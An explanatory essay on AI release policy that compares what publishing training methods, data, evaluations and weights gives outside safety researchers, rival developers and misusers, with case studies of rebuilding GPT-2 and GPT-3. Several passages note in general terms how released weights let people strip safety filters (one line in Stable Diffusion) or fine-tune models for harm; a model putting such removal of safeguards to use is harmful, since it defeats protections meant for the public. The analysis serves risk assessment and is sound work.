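# Publishing AI training methods, data, evaluations and model weights: what each gives safety researchers and rivals

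## What a lab can publish or withhold, and who uses it

For each model it builds, an AI developer can separately publish or withhold the training method, the training data, the tests it ran on the model, and the weights, which are the file of numbers that makes up the finished model. People often describe this as a choice between "open" and "closed" AI, but those labels don't show which parts are public. Outside safety researchers, competing companies, and people who would use a model to write malware or plan an attack want some of the same material, though each disclosure helps them by different amounts.

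### From raw data to a finished model

Developers build most large models through the same sequence of steps, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes. They first collect data, much of it from the internet. They then remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and try to balance topics and sources.

The next stage is pretraining. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is set by a number called a weight. The network processes billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the weights. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

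Developers then refine the base model. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as X-ray images. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want, judging by human preference or, in mathematics and programming, by whether the answer is correct. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers alternate between training the model this way and testing it until they are satisfied with the results.

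Every stage of building a model produces something a developer could publish. Data collection produces the dataset and the code that cleaned it. Pretraining produces the design of the network, the training code and its settings, logs of the run, and snapshots of the weights saved along the way. Refinement produces further example sets, the reward design, the instructions for human raters, and the final weights. Testing produces the questions, the scores, and the software that runs the tests and calculates the scores.

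### The four components

The training method consists of the model's architecture (the layout of the network), the learning algorithm, the reward design, the settings, and the engineering know-how that keeps a large run from failing. Data means the training set. A data recipe lists the sources, filters, mixing proportions and synthetic-data steps that produce the training set, and a developer can describe the recipe while keeping the set private. An evaluation tests what a model can or will do, and consists of questions, software to run them, and results. The weights are the numbers learned in training, which make up the model together with the code that runs them.

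*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists what an outsider can do with each component of a model. Trained weights alone are useless, but anyone who also has the architecture can run or fine-tune the model with very little compute. The final settings let another developer skip an expensive search and train a better model for the same money. The reward function helps a developer understand how to train similar models, and the raters' instructions show how to get good training data from human labellers. With the training data, the architecture and the training code, a developer can repeat the whole training run. The paper also lists tacit knowledge, which a lab's engineers have and outsiders lack. It is often very helpful for training an advanced model, and sometimes necessary.

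A usable release of weights always reveals part of the method, because weights need an architecture to run. The guide barely covers evaluations. It lists test data and scoring metrics under "training data", mainly as aids for retraining the model, and has no entry for tests of dangerous capabilities, which have since become a large part of what developers publish.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the same material into three categories by purpose. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The first category is access to the model itself, which includes the weights and the ability to query or adapt it. The second, for risk analysis, includes the training and fine-tuning data, documentation of how the developer collected them, and published evaluation results. The third, for replication, includes the technical paper, the training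 code, the settings, and measurements from the training run. Developers may cite intellectual property, consent or privacy as reasons to withhold risk-analysis material, and competition, intellectual property or misuse as reasons to withhold replication material.

Solaiman classifies each component by its "most straightforward use" but acknowledges that the uses overlap. She puts training data under risk analysis, for example, but replicating the same model requires all of it. Replication material can also help researchers look for bias. A component's main use therefore doesn't determine who benefits from it. Solaiman also rates replication components as high-risk for misuse because bad actors could adapt them, but that risk depends on who can afford to train a model.

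### Who gains from a disclosure

Outside safety researchers, who study a model's risks but do not work for its developer, need the weights for some of their work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that research into a model's inner workings can require direct access to its parameters and internal patterns. A programming interface (API), through which users send requests to a model on the developer's servers, does not by itself provide that access. Other work requires the training data. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a model amplifies a bias and must compare the bias in the model with that in its training set. Even a test score is hard to interpret without some knowledge of the training data, because the test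 questions may have been in it.

A rival is another developer that can train competitive models. In 2023 Seger and colleagues counted only large technology companies, state-level actors and well-funded start-ups as able to train frontier models. Such an organisation can use a good description of a method almost directly. It can also learn from another developer's weights, but it needs them less if it already has a comparable model.

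People who would misuse a model mostly want one that already works. With the weights, they can run the model without its safety filters or fine-tune it for harmful tasks. Seger and colleagues note that deleting a single line of code removes the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They estimate that fine-tuning requires about as much knowledge as a graduate course in machine learning provides. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and worry mainly about highly motivated ones.

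These groups overlap. A government can be both a rival and a misuser, and anyone can read a paper published for safety researchers.

### Reversibility and computing power

Nobody can recall model weights once outsiders have downloaded them. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but people who already have copies can still share them. The developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and people exploiting the flaw have good reason to keep the old one. Tse and colleagues describe release as one-directional, since a company can open a closed model later but cannot do the reverse. By contrast, a company that offers a model through an API can restrict or cut off access.

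A published method or dataset is no easier to take back than published weights, but it costs more to use. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running one costs far less. In *Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues calculated the hardware cost for Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model whose weights are public. A compressed version needs at least eight high-end Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, and the full-precision version needs roughly $300,000 of hardware, before the cost of servers. Users can also rent the chips, and small models distilled from large ones run on a personal computer.

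The newest open models need even more hardware to run. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Just holding them in memory takes twenty H100s with 80 gigabytes each, which would cost about $500,000 at the price Solaiman and colleagues used. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. The safety organisation Concordia AI developed their framework with Z.AI, which releases weights itself and so has a stake in that conclusion, but the hardware cost supports it for now. Training a frontier model still costs several hundred times as much as those chips.

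Both barriers change over time. Seger and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that an equally powerful model was theoretically available for $450,000 by September 2022. If a lab publishes a method that only a few companies can use this year, many more may be able to use it a few years later, when it is too late to withdraw it.

### How the choices come apart in practice

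Solaiman's gradient runs from fully closed systems through staged release, hosted access (such as a chat website), API access and downloadable models to fully open ones. A downloadable model, also called open-weight, is one whose weights anyone can get, whatever else the developer withholds. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. Companies often call both kinds "open source". Licences that put conditions on commercial use blur the distinction further, though a malicious user can ignore those conditions.

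The table compares weights and training data for seven releases. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who helped build OLMo, classes the OLMo models as fully open and the DeepSeek and Kimi models as open-weight.

| Model and developer | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Withheld, API access | Withheld |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Withheld, API access | Public summary only |
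| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Withheld, API access | Undisclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | Public | Withheld |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Public | Withheld |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Public | Withheld, collection method described |
| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | Public | Public |

In the weights column, OpenAI both publishes and withholds, so release policy varies by model as well as by company. A lab can also describe its training data without releasing it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, covers the types and quantities of training data for that model and for later releases in its lifecycle.

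A lab can publish evaluations of a model while withholding its training methods or weights. Anthropic published a lengthy system card, a report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards, for Claude Fable 5. But the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods remain undisclosed, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI withholds the weights of GPT-6 Astra but discusses its tests at some length. In a correction six days after publication, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) clarified which of its alignment tests the company had built after training, a detail that affects how far a reader can trust the scores.

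Moonshot disclosed much more about its method, releasing a detailed technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure along with the weights (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). It withheld the datasets and explained only how it had collected them, so outsiders cannot reproduce the model from scratch (Neurohive, *Kimi K3 Review*). The current example of a release that outsiders can reproduce is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six models published with 380 snapshots of the weights, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and the code for each step.

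### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a disclosure is the risk it adds beyond what people could do without it, which may be small even when the disclosure looks dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues built a six-step procedure for estimating the marginal risk of open weights. The analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. After that, the analyst looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The existing risk matters when, for example, a language model gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen. If the same information is on the internet, the accuracy of the answer does not show that the model made an attack easier.

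Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They then assessed two risks themselves and found that open image models posed a considerable marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people, because users could tune a model to a particular person and existing defences were weak. They judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low, but that judgement dates from February 2024 and needs redoing, since Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents now find previously unknown flaws.

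The result depends heavily on the baseline. An analyst can compare open weights with a world that has no such model, or with the same model behind an API whose safeguards sometimes fail. The second comparison will usually give a smaller result. The same reasoning applies to methods. If others would work out a withheld technique within months, publishing it gives it to them only those months sooner.

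Those who proposed the concept of marginal risk acknowledge that it does not weigh risk against benefit, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or cover unforeseen dangers. Bengio and colleagues add that a series of releases, each with an acceptably small marginal risk, can raise the total risk a great deal, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Estimates of marginal risk also remain scarce. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open over closed models as unclear.

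### Structured access

Structured access is a middle option between publication and secrecy, in which a lab gives approved people controlled use of a model or document without releasing it generally. Shevlane (2022) introduced the idea for AI models in *Structured Access*, treating them as tools that people can use without full access to them, as well as information to share. The developer has to restrict what users may do and stop them from bypassing those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. Shevlane therefore favoured cloud services over software that runs on the user's machine. If a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, for example, the company can inspect the training examples first.

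In its recent releases, Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners and sold Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions describes the two as configurations of one model, with the public one blocked from certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A lab could use the same approach to give a vetted researcher a confidential training report or unpublished test questions.

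Restricting access to approved users works poorly for anything people can download. Solaiman warns that approved users may pass weights on to others, and that a developer cannot fully monitor this. Access through an API is easier to police, but it allows less research than the weights do, and determined users can attack a model with queries alone. The developer also decides who gets access, even though researchers may want to check that developer's own safety claims.

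## What theory predicts about releasing methods and releasing weights

Many of the early arguments about publishing AI research came from computer security, where openness has a long tradition. In the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its whole design. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) traces "security by transparency" to this remark, but notes that hiding how a system works does, in a technical sense, help protect it.

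AI researchers borrowed the argument in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published it to show that withholding it was futile. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, published his own team's text generator in full, arguing that researchers need such tools to guard against them.

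### Attackers and defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubted that the software argument applies to AI. They set out the factors that determine whether a publication gives more help to people who want to cause harm or to people who want to prevent it.

Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have discovered its contents anyway or got them from each other, if they cannot understand it, or if they lack the money or skills to use it. The same conditions apply to defenders, but defenders also need a remedy. Their gain therefore also depends on how many people will start looking for one, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

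Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers considering a risky publication should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and should set aside the common argument that another group would soon publish the same thing. This advice is hard to reconcile with estimates of marginal risk, which shrink as other groups publish more.

By these criteria, publishing a software vulnerability usually helps defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own. Other fields have no fix this quick and complete. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to stop using master keys, one building at a time. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge helps defenders even less, since it does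 not help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble the locks more than the software. AI can imitate people, so its misuse often exploits habits that society relies on. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and nobody can patch the habit of recognising people by their voices. Automatic detection has limits too. University of Washington researchers who built Grover, a fake-news generator, found that the articles left after a detector had filtered its output were harder to detect. The defenders are also often companies like Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could discover a useful insight even if nobody published it.

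They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They did not weigh the scientific and economic benefits of publishing.

The argument is weaker where the target is software, because a patch works just as well against a flaw that an AI agent found. Flaws in the models themselves are harder to deal with because, as Seger and colleagues point out, researching them takes a lot of time and resources, and the fixes are often neither simple nor easy to apply.

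In an appendix to the paper, Shevlane and Dafoe compare who benefits from each part of a release. The people who gain most from a publication are in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use it but not to have made the discovery alone. A strong scientific insight matters most to highly capable groups that fell just short of finding it. Code matters more to less capable groups, because highly capable ones can write their own from the published paper. Weights matter most to people who cannot afford the training run.

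### An illustration with numbers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple economic model of AI performance. Hardware prices determine how much computation a developer's money buys, and the efficiency of its algorithms determines how much performance that computation produces. When efficiency improves, more people can afford a given level of performance (the "access effect"), and everyone can get better performance for the same money (the "performance effect"). Large investors therefore tend to stay ahead even as abilities spread.

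The illustration below simplifies that model and uses invented numbers. An actor's effective compute is its budget multiplied by the efficiency of its method. The leading developer has a budget of 100 and an efficiency of 3, so it trains a model at level 300. Everyone else has an efficiency of 1.

| Actor | With neither | With the leader's weights | With the leader's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small actor, budget 1 | 1 | 300, at once | 3 |
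| Rival, budget 100 | 100 | 300, at once | 300, after a training run |
| Same rival's next run, budget 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 |

The small actor reaches a level 100 times higher with the weights than with the method. The rival reaches level 300 with either, but with the method it has to pay for the training. In its next run, the rival's larger budget produces a level-600 model if it has the method, but if it has the weights alone it produces only a level-200 model, which is worse than the one it copied.

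Theory predicts that a model's weights are more useful than its training method to anyone with a smaller budget than the leader's, while the method is more useful to anyone who will spend more than the leader did. The quality of the method doesn't change this threshold.

Most people who would misuse a model have small budgets. If a dangerous ability appears at level 150, for example, they have it as soon as the weights are public, but with only the method they remain far below that level. Most outside safety researchers also have small budgets. A university group with a budget of 1 can study a level-300 model if it has the weights, but can build only a level-3 model if it has just the method. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* similarly describes many ordinary users as needing weights they can adapt and gaining little from learning how the developer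 produced them.

A published method does eventually help actors with small budgets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that better algorithms roughly tripled the effective compute of language models each year from 2012 to 2023. If public methods keep improving at that rate, an actor with a budget of 1 reaches level 300 in a little over five years without the leader's method, and in a little over four with it. Cheaper chips would shorten both waits. Releasing the weights gives the actor that level immediately.

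### What a lead is for

In the illustration, a lead is a commercial asset, but it may also give the leader time for safety work. This was Bostrom's main concern in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If every developer has the same algorithms or source code, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the leader.

Suppose the leading developer needs six more months to make an otherwise finished advanced system safe, or that the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. With a long lead, the developer can accept either disadvantage. In a close race, either one would let a less careful developer take the lead. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

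In the illustration, the leader's efficiency of 3 gives it a lead of about a year. Publishing the method lets the rival match the leader in the next generation of models as well as this one, whereas releasing the weights gives up the lead only until the leader trains a new model.

Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. It reduces the chance that a small group will monopolise advanced AI. Outsiders may correct a developer's optimism about safety, because people can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, where they get more objective feedback. And developers who expect to share in each other's success have less reason to hurry.

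He judged each form of openness separately. Publishing science and source code does the least harm in the early years, when the ideas would spread anyway before the final stage of the race. But a developer that keeps the option of becoming closed later cannot credibly promise to share the results. He thought data was similar to source code in many ways, except that datasets may contain private information and many are useful for only one application. Openness about capabilities, which developers now practise largely by publishing evaluations, helps governments prepare but may intensify the race. He did not assess trained weights as a separate form, so his racing argument applies to them only by extension.

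Bostrom was most confident that developers should share safety techniques, as long as doing so does not give away too much else. That condition is hard to meet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, is an alignment technique, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it as their example of a valuable secret, because anyone who had obtained it early could have made every later language model more useful as well as better aligned.

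### What the illustration leaves out

Weights and methods are less separate than they appear in the table. Weights can reveal a model's architecture and, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, some of the other innovations behind it. A rival can also train its own model on the copied model's outputs, or continue training the copied model itself. If it could continue that training with no loss, its budget of 200 would bring it to level 500, close to the 600 it would reach with the method. The real level is probably lower than 500, but a competent rival would get above 200.

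A developer that releases neither its methods nor its weights still cannot entirely stop rivals from copying its model. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* points out that competitors can distil a model from its outputs alone, and that a developer can hardly prevent this without making its product less useful.

Some methods greatly help actors with little money. Fine-tuning and prompting techniques cost little to apply, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams or individuals could use them to strengthen public models. Releasing methods and releasing weights then reinforce each other. A small actor with a level-300 model can use a cheap technique that would be almost useless on a model it had trained itself. Specialised models are another exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power of GPT-3, according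 to Pilz and colleagues. Many more people could use a published method for a dangerous model if the model needed that little computing power.

A secret technique also loses value when someone else discovers it or something better replaces it, which may take weeks or years. At the historical rate of improvement, the leader would lose its threefold advantage in about a year if it stopped improving. Weights lose their value to rivals even faster, because frontier developers' budgets have grown along with their efficiency. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the combined growth in effective compute at more than tenfold a year. This matters less to people who want to misuse a model, because a model that can help with an attack today can still do so when it is no longer near the frontier, unless defences have improved.

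### Knowing that something is possible

A rival can learn something valuable from a developer that publishes no technical details. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) distinguishes the danger of releasing specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from the danger of releasing a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. The idea alone can be harmful because a well-prepared developer can work out the details.

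Weights are specific data. A training method can be specific data, such as a full recipe with every setting, or an idea, such as the suggestion that a model should practise on problems with checkable answers. An idea by itself mostly helps people who are already well prepared, which in AI means rivals.

Bostrom adds that merely showing that something can be done may make others more likely to succeed at it, because they no longer have to worry that it is impossible and they know where to search. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues give GPT-3 as an example in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. OpenAI never released its weights, but the announcement probably sped up the development of similar models, partly through publicity and partly by revealing technical insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same point about reasoning models, a concept that outsiders could easily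 notice and reverse-engineer.

A company that sells a model therefore gives away some of its secret on the first day. Withholding the paper protects the details, and the only way to measure their value is to try to rebuild the model. Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is worth pursuing.

### Which to guard more closely

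The best-known argument for securing methods before weights comes from *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that stealing GPT-4 without the training recipe would do little for China, whereas the techniques American labs were then developing could help as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. He concluded that labs needed to secure their methods years before they needed the same security for weights.

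His estimate rests on a trend of efficiency improving by about half an order of magnitude a year. On that trend alone, a tenfold advantage takes two years to build up and a hundredfold advantage takes four. So the estimate holds only if rivals fail to make most of the same progress for two to four years. That seems a strong assumption, because they have capable researchers and can see what the leading models do.

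Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a more cautious version of the argument. A stolen model is useful immediately, but a thief with enough computing power and engineers can use a stolen method to improve one generation of models after another. Methods are also harder to protect, because they are spread across a company's code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff, while weights can be kept on a few secured servers. Some of the most important methods are simple enough that someone could learn them by overhearing a phone call.

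One argument for protecting weights first is that a weight file already contains the results of everything else that went into the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) calls weights a critical leverage point because they are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a thief could erase years of technological advantage, remove the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, and that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push companies to deploy models safely.

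People who would protect methods before weights can argue that any one model soon falls behind, and that companies at least know how to secure a file. Those who would protect weights first can reply that a method is useless to most people who would misuse it, and that guarding it is burdensome. Brundage notes that limiting which employees see information leaves fewer people to work on each problem, and that employees take secrets with them when they change jobs. The strictest protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe includes a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Such secrecy would also keep methods from outside safety researchers.

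Much of this disagreement comes from considering different recipients. Aschenbrenner was worried about a rival state with large data centres, and the illustration also supports guarding the method from such a rival. A public release reaches everyone, including people with a budget of 1, and the illustration supports withholding the weights from them. A lab could therefore spend more on protecting its methods from foreign intelligence services and, without contradiction, be more willing to publish a method than a set of weights.

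Aschenbrenner expected the balance to shift once models can do AI research. A thief who took the weights of an automated researcher could use it to invent new methods, so the weights would both raise the thief's efficiency and supply a model. The table's distinction would then largely disappear.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat security for methods as an addition to security for weights, because weights can reveal the methods used to produce them. A company that wants to keep a technique secret must therefore also protect the models it made with that technique. But they accept that a company that thinks its weights are the more likely target could reasonably protect them at the fourth of RAND's five security levels and its methods at only the second.

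## Attempts to rebuild withheld models

When a developer withholds part of a model and outsiders try to rebuild it, the time and money they spend and the quality of their copy roughly measure how much the secrecy protected. GPT-2, GPT-3 and o1 are useful to compare because OpenAI withheld the full-size weights of all three at launch but described its training method in detail for GPT-3, partly for GPT-2 and hardly at all for o1.

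### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 with a paper on its design and results. The model came in four sizes, and OpenAI released only the smallest, with 124 million weights. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI also withheld its training code and dataset.

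By June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a model of the same size. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on it. He had never worked with this kind of network. Google lent him the chips through a free research programme, and they were more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used.

Leahy had to guess at several details the paper left out, including how OpenAI had joined documents together. He was unsure of OpenAI's learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly training adjusts the weights at each point, and its use of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network to stop it memorising the training text. He collected his own text. He also used a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, because OpenAI's needed more memory than his chips had.

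Leahy's copy performed much worse than GPT-2. With OpenAI's help, he compared the two models on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. GPT-2 scored 18.7 on a set of Wikipedia articles and his model scored 43.8. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the scores were 8.6 and 109.5. In *Addendum* he blamed his training setup and settings, and doubted that his model wrote as well as even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He thought the faults would be easy to fix, but decided to stop there and not release the model.

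The two Brown University students, whose rebuild appeared in August, did much better. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the pair had no experience of language modelling. They started from the code for the fake-news generator Grover and kept most of its settings. Another group had already published these working settings, so the students didn't need the details that had defeated Leahy. Google again provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000. OpenAI's paper gave little information on how it had cleaned its data, and the students could not get an answer from its researchers. They had to guess, but their model's perplexity was similar to that of OpenAI's model on most datasets.

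The rebuild appeared six months after OpenAI's announcement, but other groups could have published one sooner. In August 2019 OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-size version. Nvidia had trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted staged release. Some of the delay was therefore due to other developers' restraint, which OpenAI had encouraged, rather than difficulty in working out the method.

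Four research organisations used the time to study GPT-2, including the unreleased version. Cornell researchers found that readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Another group showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse and accepted that motivated people could rebuild such models even if they were not released. With so little misuse of the versions already public, it is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm.

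Any protection that training costs provided was short-lived. By May 2024, a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024).

### GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture and training settings but withheld the weights, code and dataset, and sold access through an API.

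EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to rebuild OpenAI's GPT-3. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting model, which has 20 billion weights. Searching for good training settings at this scale was impractical for the group, so it took them from OpenAI's paper. OpenAI had not trained a model of that size, so EleutherAI chose a learning rate between those OpenAI gave for its models with 13 billion and 175 billion weights. It copied the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments, from the larger of the two.

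EleutherAI trained its model on 96 Nvidia A100 chips. The model was about a ninth of GPT-3's size, well short of a full rebuild. The group had also assembled its own training set, the Pile, with 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources. Black and colleagues thought differences in training data were almost certainly the biggest unknown in any comparison with GPT-3.

Meta built a model as large as GPT-3, described in *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022). The team largely followed GPT-3's settings, partly to reduce the risk of an unstable run. Over two months on 992 A100 GPUs, hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts, and the team swapped out more than 100 machines. At times the model's error shot up, and the engineers had to go back to an earlier snapshot and continue with a lower learning rate. Another team can't learn how to handle such failures from a list of settings, but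 Meta also published its logbook of the run, which gives later teams some of that experience.

Without worked examples in the prompt, Meta's OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of 16 standard language tasks and did worse on a few. The final training run took 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or about $1.98 million, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). Meta let anyone download the versions with up to 66 billion weights but gave the largest only to researchers who applied for it.

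An international research workshop built BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion weights, and made it free to download. The team used a French public computing institute's supercomputer (*BLOOM*, 2022). Training cost about $3 million, including experiments.

Cottier, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, surveyed these projects in 2022 and found 13 models comparable to GPT-3. He counted OPT-175B as the first successful deliberate replication, 23 months after GPT-3, but later acknowledged that he had missed some important evidence on this point. He estimated that the strongest rivals had better models than GPT-3 sooner, DeepMind after seven months and Google after about 18. He guessed that merely knowing GPT-3 existed had sped up both companies by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

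Withholding the weights made much more difference to people with little money. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could freely download a clearly better model. He was 85% confident that no academic group, very small company or independent group had replicated GPT-3 on its own. OpenAI's settings had been public all that time. This fits the theoretical prediction that a published method mainly helps those who can pay for the training run.

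The rebuilds gave safety researchers models whose internals they could study. EleutherAI released its weights partly for safety research and for work on the inner mechanisms of models, and it included snapshots from every 1,000 steps of training. But a rebuilt model is a poor guide to the original's faults. OPT-175B showed more stereotyped bias than GPT-3 in most categories of one test and was much better at recognising hate speech, so an auditor who had only OPT-175B would have misjudged GPT-3 on both points. Zhang and colleagues suspected that OPT-175B's training data, which included a lot of unmoderated social media, explained part of both differences.

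### What each missing piece cost

Cottier also estimated how much OpenAI's publications helped the rebuilders and how much the information it hadn't published hindered them. The figures are his own judgement, and the ranges show how unsure he was.

| Item | Estimated effect | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Settings (published) | Saved 8% of the computing cost of a rebuild | 1 to 20% |
| Settings (published) | Saved GPT-NeoX-20B two weeks | Zero to six weeks |
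| Training code (withheld) | Cost GPT-NeoX-20B two months | One to six months |
| Training code (withheld) | Cost OPT-175B two weeks | One to six weeks |
| Data and the code to process it (withheld) | Cost GPT-NeoX-20B four weeks | One to ten weeks |

The 8% figure shows how rough the estimates are. Cottier guessed that the search for settings takes 35% of a project's computing, while a researcher at an industry lab told him it takes about 10%. He gave the researcher's answer three times the weight of his own, for an average of about 16%. He then halved that average because the rebuilders could have started from settings published for similar models. For a project the size of OPT-175B, he put the saving at $440,000.

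The missing code delayed EleutherAI about four times as long as it delayed Meta. Most of EleutherAI's contributors worked on the project part-time, while Meta had experienced engineers who could write the code themselves. Withholding code therefore slows a weak competitor much more than a strong one.

Cottier nevertheless concluded that implementation details, such as settings and descriptions of the algorithm, had done more to spread GPT-3's abilities than code, datasets or weights had. He was ranking what had actually happened, and developers nearly always published the details immediately, whereas they released code and weights late or never. His ranking is therefore compatible with his table, in which EleutherAI lost more time from the missing code than it saved from the published settings. By the time OPT and BLOOM appeared, the leading labs had their own code and better models. He was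 90% confident that code published with such a delay would speed up a top developer's next model by no more than a month. New weights would not help much either, because computing power and skilled staff are what limit the next model.

He made an exception for code that was released with a new advance and contained efficiency improvements unknown even to the leaders. His ranking therefore applies to old artifacts and offers little reassurance about publishing new training code. He also expected the open models to at least double the amount of relevant research, so by his estimate the late releases helped researchers much more than rivals.

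Methods from other developers can help a rebuilder more than anything the original developer published. In March 2022 DeepMind published its Chinchilla results, which showed that labs had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (word fragment) of text, so GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, needed about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Cottier calculated from DeepMind's formula that a model with 15 billion weights, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, would perform as well with about 1.05 × 10²³ operations, a third as many. By comparison, OpenAI's own settings had saved rebuilders perhaps 8%.

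### Whether the leading labs became more secretive

In 2022 Cottier estimated a 70% chance that the three leading developers would, on average, publish less in each following year than they did then. He expected them to care more about protecting their technical lead and commercial secrets than about the prestige of publishing.

He was right about the leading models. OpenAI listed GPT-3's settings in full, but in 2023 it cited competition and safety as reasons to leave such details out of its GPT-4 report. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the training data of its leading models today. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) ranked models by a composite test score on 1 September and found that the top four were closed and the next four open. OpenAI's gpt-oss is open, but it isn't the company's best model.

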